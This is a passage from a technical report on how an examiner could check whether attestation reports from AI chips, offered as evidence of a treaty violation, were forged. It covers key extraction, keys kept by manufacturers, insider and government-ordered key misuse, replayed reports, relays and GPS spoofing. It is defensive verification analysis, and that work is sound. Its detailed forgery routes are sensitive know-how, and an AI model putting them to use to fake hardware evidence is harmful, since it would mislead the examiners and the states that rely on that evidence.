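| 180 days | 16,000 | 6,400 |
| 365 days | 7,900 | 3,200 |

A forger working chip by chip would have to extract a device key from every GPU in the relevant cell of the table. If half the attempts failed and ruined the chip, getting 32,000 usable keys would require about 64,000 GPUs. Buying or borrowing that many unnoticed would itself be a large operation.

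Processor keys are less of an obstacle. The server tested in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* had eight GPUs and two processors, so 32,000 GPUs would fill 4,000 such servers. If extracting one processor key from each server took 15 minutes, the whole job would take 1,000 hours, or about six months for one team working normal weeks. Opening and reassembling each machine would add time, but several teams could share the work. The forger would still need undisturbed access to 4,000 suitable servers.

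An accuser can try to avoid the problem by submitting reports from a sample of 500 chips, for example, and saying that its intelligence service could not obtain the rest. Extracting 500 keys is far easier than extracting 32,000, but 500 chips working for 90 days would perform only about 1.6% of the alleged operations. The claim about the other 98.4% would depend on the accuser's estimate of the site's size, and the examiner should not count the sample's signatures as evidence for that estimate.

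If the file contains tens of thousands of identities and the examiner suspects forgery, extracting keys from chips one by one is among the less likely explanations. Someone who could misuse the manufacturer's certificate keys would not need to extract any keys from chips.

### Whose chips the forger could use

The identities also have to belong plausibly to the accused state. An accuser can most easily obtain chips by buying them or finding them in its own country's data centres, but the manufacturer's sales records would show that those chips went to the accuser's agencies or companies. The accuser would then have to explain how thousands of them reached its rival.

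Chips seized from smugglers would suit a forger better, because their paperwork may already show them moving from the manufacturer through a reseller in a third country towards the accused state. A government that enforces export controls could accumulate such chips through its routine work, although few seizures are likely to yield thousands at once.

The most difficult case for the examiner is one in which someone intercepted a chip on its way to the accused state, copied its key and then sent the chip on. The shipping records would be genuine and the state would really have the chip, so only the forged statements would be false.

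Buyers of Intel servers have some protection against a key being copied in transit, because they can factory-reset a machine when they install it. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the reset gives the machine a new platform identity. Reports forged under the old identity then fail when a checker compares them with the owner's current records. Nvidia's device key is permanent, so a copied key would remain usable for the life of the GPU unless Nvidia revoked its certificate.

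### Matching identities to shipment and ownership records

The examiner first finds out where each named chip was sold and who has owned it since. The examiner may need the manufacturer's help to match the identity in the certificate to the serial number on an invoice. If the records show that a chip was at a Canadian university throughout the alleged run, the accuser has to explain the discrepancy.

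Sakurai's proposal would make such records easier to use. An organisation reads the permanent identifier of each server processor it owns and signs a certificate for it. A checker later compares that identifier with the one in the attestation report. If the organisation sells the machine, it revokes the certificate. Sakurai uses the processor's identifier rather than its attestation key because the key changes with every security update.

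Intel has a similar scheme in which the owner signs for each machine. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users could accept reports only from listed processors known to be in physically secure places. These schemes are meant to show that a machine belongs to a trusted organisation, but an examiner could also use the lists to look for chips that belonged to someone other than the accused state.

A computer could compare 32,000 identities with existing certificates in under three minutes, based on Sakurai's measurement of about five milliseconds of extra work per check. Getting the certificates is harder. Sakurai's prototype covers Intel, AMD and Arm processors but not GPUs, and an organisation's certificates would be weak evidence unless it issued them before the dispute.

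A scheme called Proof of Cloud uses human witnesses to confirm that a provider controls particular hardware, so the owner's word isn't the only evidence. But according to the Ritual employee's post, the witnesses have to check every processor individually, which doesn't scale, and outsiders cannot yet search the project's register.

Shipment records are least useful when chips were smuggled, which is where real violations are most likely, because the manufacturer's records wouldn't list the accused state as the buyer. The records might end at a reseller in Malaysia whether the chips later went to the accused state or into the accuser's warehouse, so the examiner shouldn't count a missing final record against either side. Even a perfect match doesn't rule out forgery, because someone could have copied the key before delivery. Sakurai explicitly excludes supply-chain compromise from the scheme's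 protection.

Patterns across the whole file may be more informative than any one record. A data centre that bought 32,000 GPUs would probably have received them in large orders, so many should share production dates and delivery routes. If a forger had collected chips from seizures, second-hand dealers and front companies, the dates and routes would vary more. But smugglers also buy in small lots, so this variation is a reason to investigate further rather than evidence of forgery.

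### Looking for one identity in two places

If someone has copied a chip's key and the genuine chip is still working, the same identity can appear in two places. For example, a GPU supposedly training a prohibited model in the accused state might also be checking in daily from a cloud company in Frankfurt. Such duplication is the clearest sign of a cloned identity, meaning one whose secret key also exists outside the chip.

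To look for such conflicts, the examiner needs records that neither the accuser nor the accused state controls. Nvidia keeps its records of attestation requests only temporarily, so the examiner should ask the company to preserve them as soon as the accusation arrives. Cloud companies' inventories and repair records can fill some of the gaps.

A large forgery is easier to catch in this way. Suppose that 1% of the genuine chips are visibly at work somewhere else. If the examiner picks *n* identities at random and investigates them, the chance of finding at least one conflict is

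*P* = 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

For 300 identities, that is about 95%, so the examiner wouldn't have to investigate all 32,000 chips. One conflict might be a clerical error or a network connection routed through another country, so the examiner would need to look closely at the first few before drawing a conclusion.

The formula assumes that the genuine chips are still in use and that somebody is recording their activity. A careful forger would choose chips that are switched off, in storage or running in systems that never send reports to Nvidia. The visible share could then be zero, and checking more chips would not reveal a conflict. The forger could also date the false reports to a period when a chip was changing owners.

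A conflict doesn't necessarily mean that someone stole a key, because a relay could also cause the conflict. Two reports that list different firmware for overlapping periods would be stronger evidence of a copied key, because one GPU can't have two sets of firmware loaded at once. Even then, the examiner has to confirm the dates from an independent record.

### Challenging the real chip

If the examiner can find the physical chip, they next send it a fresh nonce and check whether its response matches the identity in the file. If a GPU in a Canadian laboratory responds correctly, and the laboratory can show that the GPU has been there all year, the accuser's claim about that chip fails.

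The examiner or a trusted colleague has to do this in person, because a forger with the key can answer a challenge sent over the internet as correctly as the chip can. On site, they can connect the GPU to a computer that neither side has prepared and isolate both from outside networks.

Some physical differences between chips could provide a second test that doesn't depend on the key. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* measured how long different parts of a GPU took to reach different areas of memory. Small variations in these delays form a timing fingerprint. An RTX 5090's fingerprint barely changed during a six-hour run at full load, and all 358 snapshots correlated with the first at above 0.9997. The paper's classifier also distinguished that GPU from an RTX PRO 6000 without error.

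Those two GPUs are different models with different numbers of processing units, so they were fairly easy to tell apart. The paper relies on earlier research for the claim that two GPUs of the same model have distinguishable fingerprints. An examiner would need to confirm this for the model in the accusation, since a large cluster may contain thousands of chips of the same model.

The test also needs a fingerprint recorded before the dispute. Few owners are likely to have one, and it is useful only if a neutral party can show when and from which chip it was taken. A forger who has held the chip could have measured its fingerprint and might submit the recorded values, which is another reason to run the test on the examiner's own computer. The machine's operator can also refuse to run the test.

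A genuine chip's report may also differ from its earlier ones for innocent reasons. Nvidia describes a repair on Hopper GPUs that permanently switches off faulty memory channels. The repair changes the measurements in the attestation report, and drivers older than version r550.127.05 reject the new measurements as a mismatch. The attestation key may also have changed after a firmware update. The examiner should therefore compare the device identity first and then look for repairs and updates that could explain the other differences.

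The same repair could expose a forgery. Because the repair is permanent, a genuine report made after it shouldn't show the old measurements. If a workshop's records show a repair in March and the accuser presents a report from May with the old measurements, either the report is false or one of the dates is wrong. A forger who copied the key in January would have to find out about the repair to avoid this mistake.

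A successful challenge in the accused state shows that the chip named in the file exists and is there now, but someone might have copied its key before delivery and used the copy to make the earlier statements. If the challenge fails because the state says it has never had the chip, the examiner has only a denial, which an innocent or a guilty state would make.

Factory resets also complicate this check on Intel servers, because a reset machine can no longer attest under its old identity. An owner may have reset the machines as a sensible precaution after hearing about TEE.fail, so the examiner should ask when the resets happened and whether the owner also reset machines unrelated to the accusation.

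### Examining hardware for signs of tampering

Extracting a key can leave evidence on the hardware or in the building where it was done. An examiner would check GPUs for opened or damaged packages, since probing the inside carries a high risk of destroying the chip. Reports signed with a GPU's key after the GPU failed would be strong evidence that the key was copied, provided that other records show when the GPU stopped working.

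The 2025 attacks on server processors are harder to detect afterwards because the attackers needed access to the server's memory but didn't have to open the processor. Access logs, camera recordings and unexplained downtime may therefore reveal more than examining the chip. The Ritual employee argues in the post that a physical attack inside a large cloud company's data centre would be hard to carry out without traces or whistleblowers, because several people would have to know about it. That argument is much weaker for a government that works on its own servers or can order a company to cooperate and stay silent.

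Some extractions leave no physical marks. *SgxPectre Attacks* (2018) showed that software running on an Intel server could read protected memory. The attack extracted a key that decrypts the stored copy of the processor's attestation key, without physical access to the machine. Manufacturers can usually fix such flaws with updates, but the examiner should still check whether a known flaw was exploitable on the date of the report, because an unopened chip does not rule out theft by software.

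Damage can have innocent causes, since technicians replace memory, data centres move servers, and second-hand equipment often arrives scratched. Signs of tampering are stronger evidence of extraction if they appear on many of the named chips and are rare on other chips from the same site.

### A forger who holds the only copy

All four checks become much weaker if the accuser secretly holds the genuine chips, perhaps having seized them on their way to the accused state. The shipment records would then point towards the accused state, no duplicate would appear elsewhere, and the accused state would have no chip to offer for a challenge. The examiner also couldn't inspect the chips, because nobody would admit to having them.

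An accuser who has the chips may not need to extract any keys. A GPU in the accuser's own warehouse will sign a genuine report about its identity and firmware, so the accuser only has to lie about where it is. Extraction becomes useful if the accuser wants to claim that a chip ran firmware it won't load, or to keep signing reports with the chips' keys after disposing of the chips.

The examiner then has to investigate how the accuser could have acquired the chips. The examiner can compare the identities in the file with records of customs seizures, purchases through front companies and unexplained losses from resellers. The accuser should provide a complete list of the AI chips it has seized, including those it says it has destroyed, and let the examiner challenge or inspect a random selection. The list might omit the chips in question, but smugglers, shippers and resellers have their own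 records of what went missing. If hundreds of the identities in the accusation match shipments that disappeared while in the accuser's custody, the valid signatures on those chips' reports no longer support the claim that the chips were in the accused state.

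## Checking whether the manufacturer or its verification service was compromised

A forger who can use the manufacturer's own keys doesn't need to extract 32,000 device keys one chip at a time, which would be a huge operation. With one of Nvidia's intermediate certificate keys, the forger could certify 32,000 invented GPUs from an ordinary computer. If each invented GPU reported once a day for 90 days, the file would need about 2.9 million signatures. One machine producing a thousand signatures a second would finish in under an hour.

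A manufacturer may also hold copies of the secrets inside chips it has sold. Anyone who obtained them could sign false reports that appear to come from those chips, using certificates the manufacturer properly issued years earlier. If the examiner relies only on the verification service's verdicts, a forger with the service's key could sign false verdicts without a chip.

An invented chip has no factory records, and a false verdict has no chip report behind it. An impersonated chip has both, so the examiner needs to know early on whether the manufacturer still has the secrets.

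### How a secret gets into a chip

A chip can generate its own secret key and release only the public half, or the manufacturer can generate the key outside the chip and write it into the chip's fuses at the factory. In the second case, someone has the key at least briefly, and the key's security depends on what happens to the copies outside the chip.

Nertney (2023) wrote in Nvidia's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* that the company keeps the public half of each H100's device key and destroys all copies of the private half during manufacturing. The mention of copies suggests that Nvidia generates the key outside the GPU, although a chip that generated its own key might also leave a temporary copy in factory equipment.

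That promise concerns the H100. For the newer Blackwell GPUs, Nvidia describes a private signing key that it fuses at manufacture and never exposes to software, firmware or the host system. This description covers who can read the key from a finished GPU, but not whether the factory kept a copy. In a case about Blackwell chips, the examiner should ask Nvidia to confirm in writing that it also destroys any copies of this key and of the fused secret from which the GPU derives its attestation key. Anyone who kept that secret could compute the attestation key for any firmware with known fingerprints.

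Intel's server processors have two root secrets. The root seal key protects data stored on the machine, and Intel states that it generates this key randomly, burns it into the processor and then removes all traces from its systems. The processor's attestation identity comes from the root provisioning key, which Intel apparently keeps. According to technical notes by Morphisms, Intel makes these provisioning keys in an offline facility and stores all of them. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, the documentation for a confidential data-analysis system, also describes Intel as knowing each chip's provisioning key. A blog post by Safeheron, a digital-asset custody company, adds that Intel sends the keys to several production sites. This source is weak, but if it is right, someone could also have copied the keys at any of those sites.

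Intel's documents are clearer about servers with more than one processor. When such a server first starts, its processors generate shared "platform keys" and encrypt them for Intel's registration service. According to Intel's description of the service's interface, the service stores these keys and uses them to derive the public halves of the server's signing keys. Anyone who can do that should also be able to compute the private halves. Owners can avoid the permanent storage of their platform keys by registering indirectly.

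AMD does not state whether it keeps its processors' secrets, but the way it issues certificates strongly suggests that it can recreate their keys. Each processor derives its report-signing key from its firmware version numbers and a secret unique to the chip, according to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) explains that the company creates each certificate on request and does not store it. Customers can request certificates even for firmware that AMD has not yet released.

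For AMD's older server processors, the permitted version numbers allow about 537 million combinations per chip (128³ × 256), though the service may accept fewer because the specification lists an error for versions above the latest. AMD can't plausibly have recorded a public key for every combination on every chip at the factory. The simplest explanation is that it computes the keys from a retained copy of the chip's secret, though a scheme that derives public keys without the secret is possible in principle. AMD also offers cloud companies an alternative signing key, which comes from a seed that AMD maintains, according to the confidential-computing company enclaive.

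| Secret | Does the manufacturer keep a copy? | Question for the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 device key | No, according to Nertney | Who witnessed or audited the destruction? |
| Nvidia Blackwell device key | Unclear from Nvidia's description | Does the H100 promise still apply? |
| Intel root provisioning key | Yes, according to Morphisms and Sharemind | Which sites and people have had access? |
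| Intel platform keys (several processors) | Yes, unless the owner registered indirectly | How did this server's owner register it? |
| AMD chip secret | Probably, judging by how AMD issues certificates | What does the certificate service compute keys from? |
| AMD seed for a cloud company | Yes, according to enclaive | Which machines can use keys from this seed? |

If Nvidia destroys every copy of its GPUs' private keys, a forger inside the company can't impersonate GPUs it has already sold and would have to invent new ones or sign false verdicts. Servers' main processors are more exposed to forgery by their manufacturers. These processors sign the claim that a server launched a particular training program, so the examiner should assume that Intel or AMD could have produced that signature.

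### Theft by intruders

In February 2022 the Lapsus$ extortion group broke into Nvidia's network and stole signing keys. It later leaked two of the company's code-signing certificates with their keys. Both certificates had expired, but within days other criminals were using them to sign malware. The leaked keys were for signing Windows software and had no role in GPU attestation.

The most damaging theft of certificates happened at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued them for websites. Intruders entered its network in June 2011 and, from 10 July, issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed the Google one and didn't warn the public. On 28 August, a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys to expect from Google. Fox-IT,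 the security firm that investigated, found that the false Google certificate had reached about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar was bankrupt by the end of September.

DigiNotar kept its signing keys in hardware security modules, which sign with a key without releasing it. The intruders could sign certificates without copying the keys because they controlled the servers that sent signing requests to the modules. A manufacturer's assurance that "the key never left the module" therefore doesn't rule out that an intruder used the key to sign forged attestations. Fox-IT also found that the intruders had tampered with logs, and it could not match some serial numbers on the servers to any known certificate, so the total of 531 fraudulent certificates is a minimum.

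Microsoft's 2023 breach is closer to the theft of a verification service's key. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens, the group could also forge tokens for government and company email. It began reading mail by 15 May 2023. A month later, the US State Department noticed unusual access in detailed logs that many customers did not have. The intruders had reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

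A US government review board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in 2021. If the group took it that year, as Microsoft once suggested, the theft went undetected for about two years.

According to Nertney, Nvidia's verification service signs verdicts with a certificate that lasts only 24 hours, so a thief who copied one day's key could sign verdicts only for that day. Faking six weeks of daily verdicts would take 42 keys, or control of the system that issues the daily certificates. The examiner should concentrate on that system, because someone who controls it could also issue a certificate for a past day.

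The closest precedent for the theft of secrets that a factory puts into devices is the reported hacking of Gemalto, a Franco-Dutch company that was the world's largest maker of SIM cards. Each card holds a secret key that the phone company also has. In February 2015 *The Intercept* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that American and British intelligence agencies had penetrated Gemalto's network in 2010 and 2011 and collected SIM keys in bulk. The documents described agencies intercepting keys on their way from card makers to phone companies. Gemalto replied six days later that the agencies had probably attacked it, but had breached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. The agencies wanted the keys to decrypt phone traffic, and nobody reported a forgery.

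The Gemalto operation stayed secret for four or five years and became public only through a leak. DigiNotar's false certificates and Storm-0558's tokens were discovered sooner because the intruders had to use them against people who could notice. An accuser who forges chip reports can keep them private until the accusation, so the lack of an earlier alarm is weak evidence that the keys were safe.

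### A dishonest insider

The accuser could get false certificates without breaking in by recruiting or planting an employee who is allowed to request them. This would take more than one person if the manufacturer requires several people to approve each signing session. The request would look normal in the logs because it would come from the right account and an approved machine.

The insider can't easily provide a chip to match the new certificates. Unless the employee can also alter factory records, the certificates won't correspond to any production batch, test result or sale. An examiner who finds such certificates can ask who requested them. This gives the investigation a much shorter list of suspects than one into an outside theft.

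The manufacturer's first account may be incomplete. In September 2015 Google discovered from a public append-only log that staff at Symantec, then a leading issuer of web certificates, had issued certificates for Google's domains without permission. Symantec said the certificates were for testing and dismissed the employees. It first counted 23 test certificates, but a month later it had found another 164 for domains belonging to other organisations and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

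### An order from the manufacturer's government

Nvidia, Intel and AMD are American companies. If the United States is the accuser, it has legal power over the companies whose keys authenticate its evidence. Another accuser would probably have to break in or use an insider to get the same keys. Likewise, if China accused another state based on reports from Chinese-made chips, it would have legal power over the chips' manufacturers.

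The Ritual employee's post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, suggests that the American government could secretly force Intel or AMD to hand over signing keys for individual machines. It would use a national security letter, which demands records and forbids the company to disclose the demand. The author calls this idea speculative. According to the post, the government sent more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. The laws behind them cover customer and transaction records, so a demand for a signing key would probably need another legal basis.

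American courts have issued orders that come closer. In 2013 a federal court ordered Lavabit, an encrypted email provider, to surrender its private encryption keys, and the owner shut the company down. In 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to provide signed software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government withdrew after finding another way into the phone, so no appeal court decided whether the government could force a company to sign software. Both orders concerned criminal investigations, and neither required a company to create false evidence. A government willing to frame another state might avoid the courts by asking a few executives to cooperate or by stealing the keys from a company in its own country.

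China has already raised a similar suspicion. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful GPU designed for the Chinese market under US export controls. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and claims that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature, but it published no technical evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control or access them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer wrote that building in such features would help hackers.

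The dispute continued after Nvidia developed its location software. TRT World reported that the Chinese regulator had questioned whether such features could give the United States access to secure systems, and that Nvidia denied that they could.

The regulator's concern is plausible in one respect, since American legislators were proposing to require tracking. But neither the accusation nor the denial settles whether someone could forge reports, because forgery doesn't require a backdoor into a working chip. Someone with a copy of the chip's secret, or with a key that certifies new chips, can forge reports without touching the chip. Nertney's statement that Nvidia destroys private keys bears more directly on that risk, and neither side focused on it.

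Nvidia has a strong commercial reason not to help a forger. It earned about $17 billion in China in its financial year to January 2025, about 13% of its revenue. When President Trump later agreed to let it sell the more powerful H200 there, TRT World reported that analysts doubted Beijing would let Chinese companies buy the chip amid the scrutiny. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes mandatory location features, warned that distrust could push other countries towards alternative suppliers, including Chinese ones. It cited the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 and that only one commercial phone ever used.

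The Ritual employee's post quotes a former Google engineer's related argument that ordering staff to steal from customers makes no business sense, because one whistleblower could destroy the company. This is persuasive for a company acting by choice, but weaker for one under a secret order, whose managers may face prosecution if they refuse and expect the secret to hold if they comply. The Ritual employee also cautions that the argument depends on one country's legal and business setting. Still, a forged accusation is riskier for the company than secret surveillance, because the accuser has to publish the evidence or at least show it to a hostile state's experts.

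### Comparing certificates with chips produced

The examiner can ask the manufacturer to match each identity in the file to a chip it made. Nvidia keeps the public half of each H100's device key, according to Nertney, and offers the corresponding certificates through an online service that looks them up by the chip's identifier. Nvidia describes this service as publicly accessible, so the examiner can check whether the identities are in Nvidia's system without first telling the company why they matter. A match does not prove that a chip is genuine, because an intruder, an insider or a company under orders could have added false entries.

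Records from other companies are harder to falsify. Separate firms make the silicon, supply the memory, and assemble and test the finished parts, some of them in Taiwan and South Korea. Comparing only totals would be useless, because if a manufacturer makes five million GPUs a year, 32,000 invented ones would add 0.6%, a difference that chips failing testing could easily hide. The examiner needs to trace individual chips from the silicon wafer to a named buyer. The examiner also needs to check disposal records, because a careful forger might give invented GPUs the production numbers of scrapped ones, which have a manufacturing history but no sale.

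Counting certificates doesn't work for AMD processors, because AMD stores no certificates and gives every one of them the serial number zero. AMD's service also offers no way to list what it holds, according to a wiki page of the IETF, the body that sets many internet standards. The service does return an error for a chip identity that doesn't exist, so the examiner can test the named processors one by one. AMD sets the start date on each certificate one day before the date of issue, so the start date shows roughly when someone requested that copy. An accuser who claims to have collected the complete file a year ago would have to explain a certificate from last month.

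Intel has better records for servers with several processors. Its registration service accepts a new server only if each processor has signed the server's "platform manifest", and checks every signature against Intel's database of processor certificates. It also rejects any processor whose certificate has been revoked and any implausible combination of parts. The examiner should ask Intel when it registered each server in the file and whether it still has the manifest. A signing certificate for a server with no registration record suggests that someone bypassed the normal process.

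### Examining the signing devices

The devices that hold certificate keys usually keep counts or logs of what they sign. If Nvidia's signing device signed 1,032,000 device certificates while the factory made one million GPUs, the other 32,000 need an explanation. Repeated attempts and replacement certificates can account for some excess, so the examiner should compare the gap with the gap in ordinary months.

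This comparison makes less sense for AMD, which signs a new certificate for every request. The examiner would instead look for requests that did not come through the public service.

The DigiNotar breach shows why these records should be outside the control of the servers that use the module. DigiNotar also could not show when staff had inserted the smartcards that activated most of its keys. Microsoft no longer had the logs that might have shown how its signing key left its network. An examiner should ask for copies of the module's own records, the building access logs and the approval forms for signing sessions as soon as the accusation arrives, before routine deletion removes them.

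If the accuser's government has power over the manufacturer, the company may be forbidden to answer these requests truthfully. Inspectors from a third country could copy the records on site and interview staff separately. If the manufacturer refused, that wouldn't prove forgery, because the records contain trade secrets and would help anyone planning a theft. But it would leave open whether the manufacturer was involved, so the examiner should give the signatures less weight.

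### Getting the raw report and a second verdict

A forger who has only the verification service's key can't produce the chip reports that the service's verdicts are supposed to be based on. Demanding the raw reports therefore exposes this forgery, and the accuser can't forge the missing reports without a second, different compromise.

The raw report also shows any mismatches the service accepted. Nertney writes that Nvidia's service can apply a policy to reports in which some measurements don't match the approved values, if the mismatch is already known. A "pass" may therefore reflect an exception made under that policy. This description dates from an early release in 2023, so the examiner should ask which policy was in force on the date of the verdict.

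Checking the reports on a separate computer protects against a corrupted service, but Nertney warns that a local checker may have outdated information about revoked certificates. Using a second company's verifier as well can reduce the risk of error by either one. The Ritual employee complains that customers of Microsoft's cloud attestation have to trust Microsoft's signature because they can't independently verify the hardware claim behind it.

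Two verifiers don't provide independent evidence if both accept Nvidia's root key, because both would approve a nonexistent GPU if a forger had signed its identity with Nvidia's intermediate key. Reports from the servers' main processors involve a second manufacturer, so the forger would also need false identities for the processors in 4,000 servers. That is an obstacle for an intruder who has broken into only one company, but less of one for the US government, which could approach Nvidia, Intel and AMD.

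The most useful second source of evidence is one independent of any chip maker. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) name untrusted suppliers as one of the severe security challenges for checks built into AI chips. They propose combining such checks with five largely independent kinds of evidence, including devices that tap the traffic between chips, power sensors, interviews with staff and whistleblower programmes. Much of that equipment doesn't exist yet, so an examiner assessing an accusation today would have to rely mainly on people who worked at the site and intelligence from states other than the accuser.

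### When the forger impersonates real chips

A forger who has the retained secrets of real chips can defeat most of these checks. The factory made the chips, so the production count is correct. The manufacturer issued their certificates in the normal way, perhaps years ago, and the signing devices show nothing unusual. The raw reports exist, and any number of verifiers will accept them.

Access to the manufacturer's database would also make it easier for a forger to choose which chips to impersonate. A thief who extracts keys physically can use only chips within reach, but someone with the database could search the sales records for machines that the accused state bought. As with a key copied in transit, the shipping records would then be genuine, and only the attestations or telemetry attributed to the chips would be false.

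For Nvidia GPUs, the examiner can also test whether the physical chip produces the attestation key in the disputed report. Nertney wrote that the GPU generates this key deterministically at each full reset, so the same chip with the same firmware should always produce the same key. The examiner can load the firmware named in the report onto the GPU, reset it several times to confirm that the key repeats, and compare that key with the one in the report. A forger who had only the device key would have had to make up an attestation key, which would not match the GPU's.

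Some GPUs may refuse to load old firmware, which would prevent the test. The test also won't expose a forger who had the fused secret behind the attestation key, because the forger could give the same answers as the chip. AMD processors have the same problem, since AMD appears to compute the certificates from the same secret that produces the signing key. The examiner could still tell the chip and the forger apart if the owner had added another secret after delivery that the manufacturer never held. Otherwise, the examiner has to look for evidence of what the real machine was doing on the dates in the reports, such as repair records, a different firmware version in the owner's backups, or a period when the server was switched off.

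## Checking for replayed reports and false locations

An accuser can also build a false case from reports that real chips signed with their own keys. Suppose 8,000 GPUs trained large models in the accused state until a treaty banned such training, and their owner then sold them abroad. An accuser with copies of the old reports could present them as evidence that the training continued after the ban. It could also attribute current reports from a lawful data centre in Norway to a site in the accused state, or describe the records of a permitted training run as those of a prohibited one.

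Every signature in these files would be valid, the manufacturer would recognise every chip, and nobody would have copied a key. The examiner therefore has to find out what ties each report to a particular date, machine, place and workload.

### Who chose the nonce

A nonce shows that a report is new, but only to someone who knows when the nonce was first available. The nonce for Nvidia GPUs is 32 bytes long (Intel, 2026). That allows about 10⁷⁷ values, so nobody can collect signed answers to all of them in advance.

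If the accuser chose the nonces in its file, they prove almost nothing to anyone else. The accuser could have its own GPUs sign reports in March, using nonces it had just picked, and claim in October that it picked them in September. A nonce is a random number and carries no date. An honest accuser would know that its reports were fresh but couldn't prove it to others.

A nonce from a neutral inspectorate is much better evidence, provided that the inspectorate recorded each nonce and the time it was sent. If Nvidia's service chose the nonce, the examiner can ask Nvidia for the same record. It isn't clear who picks the nonce in Fleet Intelligence's daily checks, so the examiner should ask. If the agent on the server picks it, the operator could save up reports and submit them later.

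Public random numbers can help examiners detect replayed reports. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, publishes a new one every minute. A report that contains a number published on Tuesday can't be older than Tuesday. It could be newer, though, because anyone can look up that number weeks later and have a chip sign a report containing it. To show that a report already existed on a certain date, the examiner needs an independent timestamp.

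The examiner can also search for the original of a replayed report. The accuser can't change the nonce in an old report without invalidating the signature, so the copy in the file will match the original byte for byte. If the GPUs' former owner kept its reports, the examiner may find the original among them and learn its true date.

### Clocks, counters and firmware versions

A chip could include the time in each report it signs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that protection against replay may require a secure clock near the chip. Its value depends on who can set it. If the chip takes the time from the server around it, the server's administrator can make it sign any date.

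A counter is simpler. It goes up by one with each report and can never go back, so it shows the order of reports but not their dates. Suppose the accuser presents report number 5,012 from a certain GPU and dates it to September. If the GPU's new owner has report 7,300, which a neutral party received in June, the September date is false. Two different reports with the same number would suggest that someone had copied the key. The IBM and Ohio State study describes the H100's report as containing measurements and version details but mentions no clock or counter, so an examiner today will probably have neither.

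The firmware version gives a rough check on a report's date. A report can't date from May, as the accuser claims, if it lists firmware that Nvidia first built in August. Old firmware in a supposedly recent report is weaker evidence of replay, because some operators rarely update. It becomes stronger if maintenance records show that the owner updated every GPU at the site in June, but all 8,000 reports dated September still list the earlier version.

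### Tying a report to a machine

Even a nonce from the examiner doesn't show which computer produced a report. In the TEE.fail research, Chuang and colleagues passed off another computer's Nvidia report as their own. This worked because nothing tied the GPU to the virtual machine it was supposed to serve, according to the news article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

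An accuser could exploit the same gap by renting an ordinary server in the accused state and using it to forward the examiner's nonce to a GPU in the accuser's own territory. The GPU's report would be fresh and genuine, but the examiner would receive it from an address in the accused state.

To close the gap, the virtual machine first sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU and checks the GPU's report over that connection. It then gives a fingerprint of the GPU's report to the main processor, which includes the fingerprint in its own signed report. The processor's report also contains the measurement of the virtual machine's software, so the examiner can confirm that this software actually performs the check and rejects reports from other computers.

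Intel offers a combined check of a protected virtual machine and its Nvidia GPUs, and an unfinished draft submitted to the IETF defines a common verdict for the two in Microsoft's Azure cloud. An examiner who receives a combined verdict should ask whether it links the two reports cryptographically or only lists them together. A cryptographic link also depends on the main processor's key, which attackers have extracted from Intel servers with cheap equipment.

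None of this shows which building the machine is in. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* treats a machine's custody and physical security as a separate claim that someone must make and attach to the attestation. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a paper that shares its name with the witness scheme described earlier, proposes using a second root of trust to link a virtual machine's report to the physical platform and the data centre. Such a link could help a lawful cloud company show that its GPUs never left Norway, but it would help an accuser less, because the operator of a secret site is unlikely to certify its machines.

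### Tying a record to a workload

When records of a lawful run contain little information about the work, as with power readings, they are easy to relabel as records of a prohibited run. If the accused state declared a permitted run at that site, the examiner should first check whether the accuser's records match the declared run's dates and size.

Signed receipts like those Petrie and colleagues propose would contain much more detail, but an accuser could still combine them misleadingly. Suppose the treaty limit is 10²⁶ operations and a laboratory lawfully trains two models with 6 × 10²⁵ operations each. The accuser could add up the genuine receipts from both runs and falsely report a single run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

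To catch this, the examiner can trace the receipts back from the finished model and count only those that connect to it. In the example, the two sets of receipts wouldn't connect unless the second run had continued from the first model. A violator might deliberately break the connection to disguise one large run as two, so finding no link weakens the accusation but doesn't clear the laboratory.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

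A chip's signature on its own coordinates is poor evidence of its location. Satellite positioning is the obvious source of coordinates, but researchers have built equipment for about $200 that transmits false GPS signals, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. An accuser could place a transmitter next to its own chip and obtain a genuine signature on false coordinates in the accused state. Authenticated satellite signals, such as those from Europe's Galileo system, may offer more protection, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. But satellite signals often don't reach chips inside a data centre.

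Timing is harder to fake because it relies on a physical limit. A landmark, a server at a known place, sends the chip a nonce and measures the time *t* until the signed answer arrives. The signal has to cover the distance *d* to the chip and the same distance back, and it can't travel faster than light. If *c* is the speed of light, then 2*d* ≤ *c* × *t*, which gives

*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2.

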